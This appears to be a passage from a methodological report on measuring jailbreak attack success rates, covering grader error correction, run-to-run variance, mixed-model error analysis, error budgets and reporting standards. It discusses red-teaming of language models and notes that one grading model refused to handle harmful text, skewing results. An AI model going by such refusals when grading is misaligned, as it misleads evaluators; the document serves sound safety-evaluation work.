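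A team that has human labels can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it should widen the margin of error too, because the labels only estimate the grader's error rates. If m is the measured rate on n responses, and people have labelled n₁ real successes and n₀ real failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√(m(1 − m)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

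In the earlier example, the measured rate m was 6.7% on 1,000 responses, and the corrected rate is 2%. If the grader's error rates were estimated from 50 labelled successes and 200 labelled failures, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.9 points, which is too wide to tell a nearly perfect model from one that fails 5% of the time. The usual uncorrected interval, from about 5% to 8%, is much narrower but excludes the true rate.

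About the same amount of labelling can achieve more if people read responses from the test itself. They could check all 67 flagged responses, of which 18 are real, and a random 200 of the 933 that the grader passed over. If those 200 contain no successes, the 933 probably contain no more than about 14. The true rate is then between 1.8% and about 3.2%. (How best to divide a fixed number of labels is a matter for the error budget.)

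Responses on which graders disagree can include most of the successes, but unanimous verdicts need some checking too. In Wan and colleagues' test, the eight graders disagreed on 112 responses, which included 39 of the 48 successes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, one grader judged each response five times, and the annotator agreed with it on only 63 of 80 responses for which its verdicts were unanimous.

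Better grading instructions can prevent some errors. The JADES grader breaks a request into up to five weighted questions, removes irrelevant sentences from the response, and scores the rest against each question. It gave the response listing baking ingredients 0 for materials (weight 0.35), 0.25 for assembly (weight 0.45) and 0 for detonation (weight 0.20). The weighted total was 0.11, below the 0.25 cutoff for a partial success.

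Davis and colleagues have a model read only the response and reconstruct the request it would answer. A second call to the model writes five similar requests, and a third judges whether each one or the reconstruction is closer to the original request. The attack counts as a success only if the reconstruction is closer in most of these comparisons. For the attack mentioned earlier, this cut the spread between grading models from 82 points to 12. The method is deliberately cautious and misses real successes when the response contains too little information to reconstruct the request.

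Structured graders also did best in Mu's comparison, where JADES and StrongREJECT ranked first and second on both test sets. Chu, Li and colleagues reported 98.5% accuracy for JADES on their own 400 responses, but Mu found 92.3% on the same collection with a different underlying model. Mu's scores do not fit the number of successes in the original labels, so the labels may have differed too. The lower figure is safer to plan with.

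A more cautious model can make a worse grader. When Chu, Li and colleagues ran most of JADES on GPT-4.1, the verdicts matched those of the GPT-4o version only about 61% of the time, because GPT-4.1 often refused to handle the harmful text. With a smaller version of GPT-4o, they matched 97% of the time. A test that records the grader's refusals as failed attacks would make the target model look safer.

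### What would settle the dispute

Labelling a few hundred of the responses that the screening grader did not flag could answer the main objection to the coin-flip study. Combined with the existing labels and suitably weighted, the new labels would give each grader's true and false positive rates for the whole test. If the false positive rate were only a few per cent, the near-chance accuracy would be largely due to the screening.

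The data are public, so someone could run the JADES grader or a leading 2026 model on the responses that defeated the other four graders. Accuracy near 90% would show that the older graders were at fault, while accuracy near 50% would suggest that the labels are unreliable or that the definition of harm is too vague to apply consistently. A second group of people relabelling a sample could distinguish between those two explanations.

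A new study could avoid the problem by drawing responses at random from several current models and attacks, with and without repeated attempts. At least two people would label whether each response shows intent to comply and whether it gives usable help, without knowing the model, the attack or any grader's verdict. If a grader's error rates were similar across models, its comparisons between models would be trustworthy even if its estimates of attack success rates were biased. If its error rates varied as much as those of HarmBench's classifier did between Llama 2 and Llama 3, ranking models with similar attack success rates would require human labels for each model.

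## How much the rate changes when the test is repeated

Running the same jailbreak test twice, with the same requests, attack, model and grader, usually gives two different attack success rates (ASRs). Maple and colleagues, who built the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, warn that randomness in the attack, the model's responses and the automatic grading makes a single ASR harder to reproduce. ICLR's *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware as a source of variation and criticizes evaluation software for often treating language models as if they always gave the same output.

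Testing more requests removes only part of this variation, because some changes affect one request at a time and others affect the whole list.

| What changes between runs | Which requests it affects |
|---|---|
| The model's sampled responses | Each one separately |
| The attack's random seed | Each one separately if the attack starts a new search for every request; all of them if one search produces text for the whole list |
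| Rounding on the server, even at temperature zero | Mostly each one separately |
| The prompt template, such as the model's standing instructions | All of them |
| The grader's version or instructions | All of them, though some more than others |
| An unannounced update to the model | All of them |

If a request succeeds with probability p each time, its result varies between runs with variance p(1 − p). Requests that always succeed or never succeed add nothing. Let W be the average of p(1 − p) over the list, n the number of requests, and S the standard deviation of the shocks that hit every request at once. Then

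variance of the ASR between runs = S² + W ÷ n

Suppose that, on a list of 100 requests, changes that affect each request separately move the attack success rate by 3 percentage points, and changes that affect all requests together move it by 4. The total is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. With 10,000 requests, the first part shrinks to 0.3 points, but the total is still about 4.

### Temperature zero does not fix the output

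*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* sent 700 attack prompts to the open model Vicuna a second time at temperature zero, and 6.3% of the responses changed, even though a model at that setting always picks its most likely next word. The changed responses matched the originals for a median of 448 characters before diverging. When two words are almost equally likely, small rounding differences decide between them, and the rounding depends on which other prompts the computer is processing at the same time.

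Commercial models can vary much more. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical responses 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. Most changes of wording wouldn't alter a grader's verdict, so the effect on an attack success rate is smaller than these figures suggest. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes reproducibility notes for JailbreakBench, puts the difference between running a model locally and querying it through a provider at 1 to 3 points at most.

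Graders are inconsistent too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the same grader at temperature zero changed its score on 17.6% of repeated calls and its verdict on 4.7%.

An unannounced model update can distort a comparison far more. After JailbreakBench published its attack prompts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. Anyone who repeated the test later would have been testing a different model under the same name. JailbreakBench's leaderboard now records the date of each evaluation, which at least helps readers notice the problem.

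### Three runs that contradicted two

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* examines whether different safeguards fail on the same requests. Some overlap would arise even without safeguards, since some requests are easier than others. To measure this baseline, the researchers attacked the unprotected model three times with new random seeds and calculated how far each pair of runs agreed on which of 100 requests succeeded. They measured agreement with a correlation, φ, which is 1 if exactly the same requests succeeded in both runs and 0 if the runs overlapped no more than chance would predict.

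On Llama 2, the three pairs of runs gave correlations of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, the researchers had only the 0.504, which was at least as high as the correlation between any two safeguards. They could have concluded that safeguards failed together no more than two runs of the attack did, which would have confirmed their result on Vicuna. The third run lowered the average to 0.304, and eight of the 21 pairs of safeguards were above it. The researchers decided that the comparison could not show whether safeguards on Llama 2 failed together more than repeated runs did.

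The trouble was that the attack rarely worked there, succeeding on about 15 requests in 100. When two runs each break 15 of 100 requests,

φ = (shared successes ÷ 100 − 0.15²) ÷ (0.15 × 0.85)

Nine shared successes give a φ of 0.53, five give 0.22 and four give 0.14, so a change in four or five requests can produce nearly the whole spread. On Vicuna, where about 74 requests succeeded, each shared request moves φ by about 0.05 instead of 0.08, and the three estimates were closer together (0.658, 0.637 and 0.564).

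Even three runs provide little evidence. Each run appears in two of the three pairs, so one unusual run could have lowered two of the estimates. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the third run was unusual or the first two agreed by chance.

The ASR varies less between runs than the list of broken requests does. Against a safeguard that screens prompts and responses with a second model, one attack on Vicuna succeeded 22%, 17% and 19% of the time in three runs. But two runs with the same ASR can break different requests. At a correlation of 0.304, two runs that each break 15 requests have about six in common, so a developer who fixed the 15 found in one run would still face about nine others in the next.

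*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, is a partial counterexample. It ran 60 cases three times and found that the overall attack success rate stayed fairly stable. In 27 of the 30 risk categories, the number of successes varied by no more than one across the runs. But the categories averaged only two cases each, which left little room for more variation.

For jailbreaks, the attack seems to contribute more of the variation between repeated tests than the grader's inconsistency. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* graded identical responses twice and found an average correlation of 0.926 between the two sets of verdicts, compared with 0.620 between separate runs of the attack on Vicuna. Replacing the grader has a larger effect than rerunning it. A second company's grader agreed with the first on only 78% to 87% of responses in samples from the three runs.

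### When a jailbreak has to pass more than once

Monteuuis and colleagues report in their abstract that attack success rates fall by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak has to succeed more than once. In their results section, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the rate by 12 to 24 points across 11 combinations of attack, model and grader. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

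The drop mostly reflects inconsistent grading, not jailbreaks that work once and then fail, because the experiment repeated the grader's verdict. When the team set the grader's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared in every combination, so they attribute it entirely to the grader's inconsistent verdicts. Hughes and colleagues provide better evidence on whether jailbreaks keep working. When they sent successful prompts again, only about 20% of the responses were harmful.

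The drop does not show that the original ASRs were too high, although Monteuuis and colleagues say it does. If a grader recognises a real jailbreak nine times out of ten, the probability that it flags the jailbreak ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the jailbreak would usually fail the stricter test. The drop does show that many of the responses were close to the grader's borderline, and that reports should state the grader's temperature. For one multi-turn attack, 86% of jailbreaks received ten harmful verdicts at a grader temperature of zero, compared with 32% at a temperature of one.

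The team also ran each attack with five random seeds. The ASR usually varied by no more than 20 points between seeds, but in one case it varied by 50. These ranges are hard to interpret because the test set had only ten requests, so a single request moved the rate by ten points. The margins of error in the appendix are calculated for 1,000 requests, but JailbreakBench contains only 100. With five seeds, 1,000 requests would make 5,000 results, and an ASR of 80% would have a margin of about 1 point. The ten requests tested make only 50 results, which gives a margin of about 11 points. Even that is too small, because the five results for each request are correlated.

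### Messing's Total Evaluation Error

Small experiments like these change one or two things at a time. Messing proposes a way to measure several sources of variation at once, called Total Evaluation Error. It uses a mixed model, a standard statistical tool that splits each result into a sum of effects. In the safety test, the result is one grader's verdict on one response:

Y = μ + α + ρ + τ + λ + (αρ) + (ατ) + (ρτ) + (αλ) + (ρλ) + ε

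- μ is the overall average.
- α is the item, here a prompt together with a model's response to it. Some responses are more clearly unsafe than others.
- ρ is the wording of the grader's instructions.
- τ is the grader's temperature.
- λ is the grader's overall strictness.
- The terms in brackets are interactions. For instance, (αλ) is large if one grader is strict about fraud and another about weapons, even when both flag the same number of responses.
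- ε is whatever remains, including changes when the same grader sees the same input again.

Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, three for each of 12 hazards, and collected responses from one model each by Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. After three refusals were dropped, 141 items remained. Each of three AI graders judged every item eight times for each combination of five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 verdicts.

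The interaction between item and grader accounted for 43.9% of the variance in a single verdict, more than any other component. The graders disagreed mostly about which responses were unsafe, and much less about how many. Averaging over all the items cancels out many of those disagreements, so the components' shares of the variance in the average are very different.

| Component | Share of the variance in the average | Averaged over |
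|---|---|---|
| Grader panel (overall strictness) | 43.8% | 3 graders |
| Differences between items | 20.8% | 141 items |
| Item by grader | 16.7% | 423 combinations |
| Instruction wording by grader | 12.4% | 15 combinations |
| Instruction wording alone | under 0.5% | 5 wordings |

The similarity between 43.9% and 43.8% is a coincidence. The table implies that overall strictness accounts for only about 1% of the variance in a single verdict. It dominates the variance of the average because the average covers only three graders, while disagreements about particular responses are spread over 423 combinations. Shared shocks behave this way and are easy to miss when looking only at individual verdicts.

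The usual standard error is the spread of the results across items divided by the square root of the number of items. Because it is calculated from one grader and one set of instructions, it doesn't reflect how much all the results would have shifted together under another grader. Across the safety application and the one that rated texts for political ideology, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Correct intervals would be about two to three times as wide.

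The size of the shortfall depends on whether the graders' strictness counts as error. Treating the three graders as fixed leaves their strictness out and gives a shortfall of 43% for the safety test. Including the missing 43.8% of the variance would raise that to about 57%, within Messing's range. In simulations, the usual intervals also missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the shared error in the estimate stayed the same.

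These percentages should not be applied to jailbreak tests. The prompts were plain requests with no attack applied, and 94% of the verdicts were "safe". The graders were unanimous on most items, so a few borderline responses produced most of the disagreement. Switching to a statistical model better suited to such lopsided results raised the share for the item-by-grader interaction from 44% to 87%, and Messing warns that the exact figures do not transfer to tests with other rates. Each of the four models answered each prompt only once, so the study does not measure how much an attack or a model's responses would change on a second run.

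### NIST's model

NIST's AI 800-3 also recommends mixed models, but its version is narrower. NIST applied it to 22 leading models on three benchmarks whose questions have known answers, so it did not need a term for the grader. The mixed model separates variation between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question in word problems about tables than in problems about logical fallacies, but their performance varied more between questions.

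The variance of an attack success rate (ASR) can be split in the same way. Suppose 20% of requests succeed half the time and the rest never do, so the average ASR is 10%. The usual variance, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, is then the sum of 0.05 within requests and 0.04 between them. If a team reruns the same 100 requests, only the within-request variance contributes, and the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. If it draws 100 new requests, both contribute, and the standard error is 3 points. Running each request ten times would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points for the same requests, but only to 2.1 points for new ones.

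NIST finds that the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for performance on a fixed list of questions, whereas Messing finds them too narrow. Both can be right, because NIST estimates how a model would do on exactly the same questions, marked the same way, while Messing also allows for other questions, instructions and graders. A red team has to decide which of these it means by "repeating the test" before it can say how repeatable the result is.

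### Is the choice of grader noise or bias?

One could conclude from Messing's figures that a test should use several graders and average their scores. One argument is that a benchmark's designers could reasonably have chosen a different grader, so a result that depends on their choice is less certain than it looks. Averaging also makes it harder for a developer to gain by trying several set-ups and reporting only the best result. In a simulation based on the safety data, that gain was about 6 percentage points on average.

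There is some evidence that averaging also improves accuracy. In another of Messing's tests, nine people judged which country each of 50 texts favoured. A single AI grader, using one set of instructions and one temperature, matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average. Averaging over graders and temperatures raised that to 80%. The best single set-up reached 84%, but a researcher would have needed the human labels to identify it.

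Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) argue in *CyclicJudge* that a grader's strictness should be modeled as a fixed bias rather than random noise, because a strict grader is strict every time. They had five AI graders score three models' conversations on 80 questions from MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness. With one grader and one conversation per question, the choice of grader accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score. For the weakest model, ten times as many questions would have reduced the standard error only from 0.99 to 0.97 on the ten-point scale.

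The bias also differed between models, by up to 1.7 points for a single grader. As a grader, Alibaba's Qwen ranked itself first, while the other graders ranked it last of the three. Repeating a comparison that relied on Qwen would not have corrected the order.

Zhu and colleagues propose giving each grader an equal share of the conversations in rotation, which cancels the graders' biases at the same cost as using one grader. The biases cancel only because their model defines them as differences from the panel's average, so they add up to zero. If all five graders are too lenient, the rotation does not reduce their shared leniency.

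Jailbreak graders may well share errors that averaging can't remove. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, and three graders wrongly flag 2%, 4% and 12% of its responses. Their average attack success rate is 6%, and adding a fourth grader with similar faults won't bring it near zero. Only a comparison with human labels would reveal the problem. The four graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often made the same mistakes, so averaging their results would not fix them. Messing concedes that averaging leaves any shared bias intact, and the formal model treats graders as fixed choices because there is no natural population of graders to sample from.

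The bias view is stronger when the aim is to estimate how often a model gives harmful help, because that quantity doesn't depend on which graders are available. But human labels are expensive and imperfect, and a team without them can use the spread across a panel of graders as a minimum for the uncertainty. The spread is also useful when comparing attack success rates from two papers that used different graders.

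### A replication that could decide it

No study described here repeats a whole jailbreak test often enough to measure the shared shocks. With R runs, the estimated standard deviation between runs has a relative standard error of roughly 1 ÷ √(2(R − 1)), which is 50% for three runs and about 24% for ten. Three runs can therefore show that a result is unstable but not how unstable it is.

A team could run two or three attacks on two models ten times each, with new seeds, and save the response and outcome for every request. Nguyen and colleagues already ask researchers to publish records of individual attempts. If the ASR varied by 5 points between runs, but separate changes to each request would produce only 2.2 points of variation, the shared shocks would account for about 4.5 points. Spreading the runs over several weeks and including an open model with fixed weights would help separate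 silent updates from other causes.

Several graders from different developers would then judge all the saved responses, and people would label a random sample without seeing the graders' verdicts. If some graders' rates were above the human-labelled rate and others below it, and their average was close to it on both models, averaging would be a reasonable substitute for human labels. If most graders erred in the same direction, or erred more on one model than on the other, the choice of grader would bias the estimate. That bias would need correcting, because adding graders would make the estimate more repeatable without removing it.

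## Drawing up an error budget

Human labels, repeated runs and a second reading of the request list each measure one source of error. An error budget collects those measurements in one table, so that a team can see how uncertain its attack success rate (ASR) is overall and which error to work on next. The budget below uses illustrative figures from one invented test.

### The decision and the target quantity

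A developer has to decide whether to delay a chat model until a new filter is ready. It wants to know how often a published jailbreak gets the model to give usable help with fraud. It draws 100 requests at random from several thousand fraud requests it has collected, and tries the jailbreak once on each. An automatic grader counts 30 successes. The usual 95% margin of error is about 9 points, so the developer could report 30%, with a range of 21% to 39%.

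Before drawing up an error budget, the developer should write down exactly what it is estimating. Here the target is the share of the collected requests on which one attempt with a specified attack, against the current model at its ordinary settings, produces text that a fraudster could use. What counts as an error depends on this definition. Leaving other attacks untested causes no error when the target covers only one attack, but it matters a great deal if the developer wants to know how often fraudsters succeed with whatever attack they choose.

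In earlier tests of the same model, people identified 200 real successes and 200 real failures. The developer's grader counted 180 of the successes and 16 of the failures as successes, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.90 and its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.08. With several attempts per request, the developer would have to measure both rates on the verdict for the whole request, because the chance of at least one false positive grows with each attempt.

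The developer also repeated the whole test with new random seeds. Results for individual requests changed between runs, and the measured rate also shifted for all requests together, with a standard deviation of 3 points for this shared shift.

### From ±9 points to ±14

The first step is to correct the grader's bias, which lowers the estimated success rate from 30% to (0.30 − 0.08) ÷ (0.90 − 0.08), or about 27%. On average, about 24 of the 30 recorded successes would be real, and the grader would have missed about three others.

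Because the correction divides by 0.82, it multiplies every random error in the measured rate by 1.22. The sampling error grows from 4.6 points to 5.6, and the shift between runs grows from 3 points to 3.7. The human labels add further error because they only estimate the TPR and FPR. The table gives each random error as one standard error of the corrected rate. The last two rows come from checks described below.

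| Source of error | Size | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which requests the developer drew | 5.6 points | Either | 30 successes in 100 |
| Shifts between runs | 3.7 points | Either | Repeated runs |
| Estimate of the FPR | 1.7 points | Either | 200 labelled failures |
| Estimate of the TPR | 0.7 points | Either | 200 labelled successes |
| Harmless requests on the list | Up to 8 points | Makes the rate too high | Second reading of the list |
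| Attacks not tried | At least 12 points | Makes the rate too low for an attacker who can choose | A second attack |

Independent random errors partly cancel, so the developer adds their squares and takes the square root (adding "in quadrature"):

√(5.6² + 3.7² + 1.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 7 points

The combined standard error is about 7 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points, so the interval runs from about 13% to 40%. The sampling of requests accounts for 65% of the variance, differences between runs for 28%, and labeling for 7%.

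Adding the four errors would give 11.7 points and a margin of 23, which is too pessimistic here because it assumes that all four are in the same direction at once. If some of the errors were correlated, for instance because the labelled responses came from the same unusual run as the test, the right margin would be between 14 and 23.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) checked the grader part of this calculation with 10,000 simulated tests at each of 21 true rates. The grader had a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. Intervals that ignored its errors almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. Intervals that corrected for the errors and included the uncertainty of the labels contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

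### Errors that point one way

Suppose two reviewers re-read the 100 requests and judge four harmless and six borderline, and people confirm that the model answered all ten. Removing the four harmless ones lowers the estimate to (0.268 − 0.04) ÷ 0.96, or 24%. Removing all ten lowers it to 19%. Borderline cases can outnumber clear ones, as they did among the political requests that Chouldechova and colleagues re-read.

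Suppose the developer tries a second attack on the same 100 requests, and people confirm that it succeeds on 12 that the first attack had not broken. An attacker who has both attacks then succeeds on about 39%. A third attack could raise that figure but not lower it. The developer can't use the results of Maple and colleagues to estimate the error from untried attacks, because those results came from small open models and partly reflect extra attempts. In that study, the share of requests broken by at least one setting was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share broken by the best single setting.

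These two errors do not belong under the square root with the others. Adding the 8 points for disputed requests in quadrature would widen the interval to about 6% to 48%, raising the upper end by 8 points because of an error that can only have made the rate too high. The interval would also no longer describe how far results would scatter if the developer repeated the test, since the same ten requests would be on the list each time if it were reused. Whether to count those requests depends on what the developer means by harmful, and repeating the test cannot settle that.

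The developer should therefore correct any bias it has measured, such as the grader's. When the size of a bias depends on a judgement, it can report the result under both judgements. When it knows only a minimum, as with untested attacks, it can report a lower bound.

### Spending the next dollar

The developer can now calculate how different kinds of extra work would change the 14-point margin. The calculation also assumes that a third of the variation in verdicts comes from chance within each request and the rest from differences between requests.

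| What the developer adds | Extra work | New margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | ±13.6 points |
| 200 more labelled successes and 200 more labelled failures | 400 labels | ±13.3 |
| Nine more attempts at each request in the same run | 900 attempts | ±12.2 |
| A second run on the same requests | 100 attempts | ±11.8 |
| Human verdicts on all 100 responses, replacing the grader's | 100 labels | ±11.3 |
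| 100 new requests in the same run | 100 attempts | ±11.2 |
| 100 new requests in a second run | 100 attempts | ±9.9 |

The last option is the best because it reduces the two largest errors at once. Even without extra attempts, the developer could have reduced the margin to 11.8 points by splitting the original 100 requests into ten batches, each with its own random seed. This works only if the shared shifts come from the seed, since an unannounced model update would affect every batch.

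Extra attempts are poor value for estimating ASR@1. With N requests and R attempts at each, the variance of the average is

(variance between requests) ÷ N + (variance within requests) ÷ (N × R)

For a fixed total of N × R attempts, the first term shrinks as N grows and the second stays the same. Making one attempt per request is therefore best until the developer has used every request on the list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) proves a similar result for benchmarks scored by AI graders, where adding items reduces the error from differences between items, while repeating calls reduces only the noise in the calls. If the target is ASR@50, however, the developer has to make at least 50 attempts at each request.

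**Human labels.** *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) prices a human judgement at $5. At that price, 400 more labels for checking the grader would cost $2,000 and narrow the margin by 0.3 points. Reading all 100 responses would cost $500 and narrow it by 2.3 points, because the grader's errors would drop out altogether. With a test this small, the developer hardly needs an automatic grader. (Experts who can judge responses about weapons would cost far more than $5.)

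Reading all the responses in a 10,000-response test would cost $50,000. If the grader flags 30% of them, about 80% of the flagged responses and 4% of the others will be successful jailbreaks. A team that reads only the flagged responses will miss the successful jailbreaks among the others, which make up 2.7 percentage points of the true rate.

Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey sampling, gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. For 200 labels, it assigns 94 to the flagged responses and 106 to the unflagged ones, which were graded as failures. The unflagged group gets more labels because it is more than twice as large, even though its responses are more alike. The resulting estimate of the true rate among the 10,000 responses has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points from labeling 200 responses chosen at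 random.

A separate set of labels for measuring the grader needs a different split. Lee and colleagues' rule for an accurate grader is

labelled failures ÷ labelled successes ≈ (1 ÷ measured ASR − 1) × √(FPR ÷ (1 − TPR))

which is about two to one here. Dividing the developer's 400 labels into 270 failures and 130 successes would lower the error they contribute from 1.8 points to 1.7. At this rate the split hardly matters, but it matters more when successes are rare.

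Lee and colleagues also ask when a team should rely on people alone. With 400 human labels and unlimited responses to grade, this grader would give a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 for 400 human labels alone. A much worse grader would have no such advantage. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, none of the seven AI graders they examined was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

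Messing finds that using several graders is often the best use of the budget. He used the variances in the AILuminate data to project the standard error of 360 possible designs. The starting design has 141 responses, one grader, one wording of the instructions and no repeats. Using fewer responses and more graders would lower the standard error by 9% at the same cost. Grading all 141 responses with three graders and three wordings would lower it by 49% but cost nine times as much.

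If every verdict had an independent error, nine times as many verdicts would have lowered the estimate's error by 67%. The full design, with five wordings, three graders and eight repeats, needs 120 times as many verdicts as the starting design but lowers the error by only about another 5%. The extra repeats average out noise that was already small, while the number of responses and graders stays the same.

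These are projections for plain requests with no attack, so a red team would need its own pilot. Messing checked the general approach against known answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then new wordings.

A second grader would help much less in the fraud example. Messing measures how much a result depends on the choice of grader, and the developer has already used human labels to correct its grader's average leniency. A more accurate grader would still be useful: with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.03, it would reduce the margin to about 12 points. The developer could measure those rates by running it on the 400 responses that people have already labelled.

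Better instructions may be the simplest way to reduce grading error. RAND, a research organisation, compared ways of building automatic graders on several datasets, including HarmBench. A single rubric reduced grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points on a normalised scale and outperformed more complex pipelines.

When several graders are available, splitting the work evenly among them is usually wasteful. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) points out that a small specialised grader may be more reliable than an expensive general one on some subjects, and that easy cases don't need the most expensive model.

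### Three uses, three budgets

The worked example estimates an absolute rate, so every error in the table counts in full. The request list is especially important, because a developer that wants to predict how many fraud attempts will succeed after release needs requests that resemble what fraudsters ask for. Weighting the requests to match real misuse may help more than adding another 100.

When the developer compares two models, some errors shrink and others grow. Suppose a second model is jailbroken by 38 of the same 100 requests, including 24 that also jailbroke the first. Correcting both results with the same TPR and FPR gives the first model a lead of 9.8 points. The margin of error on that lead is about 12 points if the shifts between runs affect both models equally and cancel, and about 15 if they are independent. The developer can't rule out in either case that the models are equally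 safe.

Grader error could also reverse the models' ranking. If the grader's false positive rate were 0.20 on the second model's responses, that model's corrected rate would be (0.38 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70, or about 26%, slightly below the first model's 27%. A budget for comparing the models should therefore pay for labels on both models' responses.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows with real data that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of labels can make the comparison between them less accurate. Two AI graders marked the models' answers to biology questions with known correct answers. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the graders' raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. The shared correction put it 22 points behind with one grader and 33 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

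The same correction with separate labels for each model gave intervals too wide to be useful. Another method, which starts from the human-labelled average and uses the grader only to refine it, got the direction right but overstated the lead, putting it at 13 to 15 points.

Fiedler recommends calculating TPR − FPR for each model before trusting any correction. This difference is 0.82 in the fraud example but was as low as 0.09 for one model in the biology test. The correction divides any mismatch between the models by this number, so a low value magnifies the mismatch. If the grader is that poor, or its accuracy differs clearly between the models, the researchers should make a weaker claim. Fiedler advises against picking whichever method gives the most favourable answer.

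Detecting a small difference between low failure rates takes many requests, even with a perfect grader. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 requests, the chance is 23%.

Testing a jailbreak rate against a pass/fail threshold requires only a one-sided confidence limit. In the fraud example, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 27% plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 38%. The model would pass a requirement to stay below 40% and fail one to stay below 35%, even though the estimate is below both. The developer has to set the threshold before seeing the result, because otherwise it could choose one that the model passes.

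For a strict threshold, the useful result is usually a test in which no jailbreak succeeds. If all n requests fail, the true success rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 requests without a success, and Kaur puts the number for 0.1% at about 3,000.

If the grader misses 10% of real successes, the test needs about 332 clean requests instead of 299. With a false positive rate of 0.08, the grader would wrongly flag about 24 of 299 responses from a perfectly safe model, so people would have to read every flagged response. If the list contains near-duplicates, it has to be longer still.

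Kaur adds that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, not 100. Independent trials would require other people to start from scratch.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur describes a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts out thinking safe and unsafe equally likely. The test result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Getting evidence that strong takes 915 clean requests if the test must distinguish a 1% failure rate from 0.5%, and about 9,200 if both rates are ten times lower.

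### What to report

Four proposals for better reporting each cover part of the budget.

| Proposal | What researchers should report | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | The threat model; target quantities that make sense to compare; a check that the requests are really harmful; grader accuracy for each model and attack | How much results vary between runs |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The success rule; attempts, search effort and stopping rule; results for unmodified requests with the same number of attempts; saved responses; repeated complete runs | How to combine the errors into one margin |
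| Maple and colleagues | The ASR at every setting tested; the best and the average; variant sensitivity and union coverage | Grader error, and how much of the union comes from extra attempts |
| Messing | How much variance comes from graders, instructions, temperature and items; an interval that includes all of it | Whether the grader is right and whether the test covers the target |

The proposals complement each other. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with unmodified requests provides the baseline that Maple and colleagues' union coverage lacks.

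A report that follows all four would be long, and many developers publish far too little to follow any of them. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials.

In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, the model gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. It had answered each prompt five times, but the report did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers could not calculate the rate per response.

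Intervals can also leave out the error that matters most to readers. Messing notes that OpenAI's system cards calculate intervals by resampling attempts at the same problems, which OpenAI warns can make them too narrow. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, the published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

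A minimum report drawn from these proposals would contain:

- the target quantity, including what counts as success, which requests it covers, what the attacker can do and how many attempts count;
- the number of successes, requests and responses, with the rule that turns several responses into one verdict;
- how the team chose the requests, and how many a second reader considered harmless or borderline;
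- every attack and setting the team tried, with its ASR, and the result for unmodified requests with the same number of attempts;
- the grader's TPR and FPR for each model, with the number of labels behind them;
- the number of complete runs and the ASR in each;
- the corrected rate, its interval and the errors that the interval covers, followed by the one-way errors it leaves out.

The team should also keep the outcome for each request, so that others can make paired comparisons. For the fraud test, the last item could read: "The attack succeeds on about 27% of the developer's fraud requests in one attempt, with a 95% interval of 13% to 40% that accounts for the sampling of requests, uncertainty in the grader's error rates and differences between runs. Excluding ten disputed requests, the estimate is about 19%. An attacker who also has the second attack succeeds on about 39%, and more attacks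 could raise the rate further."

### Objections to error budgets

An error budget can make rough guesses look more precise than they are. If the developer estimated the 3-point shift between runs from only three runs, the true value could easily be 1.5 or 4.5 points, and the full margin would then be about 12 or 16 points instead of 14. That uncertainty is a reason to round the result and say how many runs it is based on. Leaving the shift out would amount to assuming that it is zero, which the repeated runs contradict.

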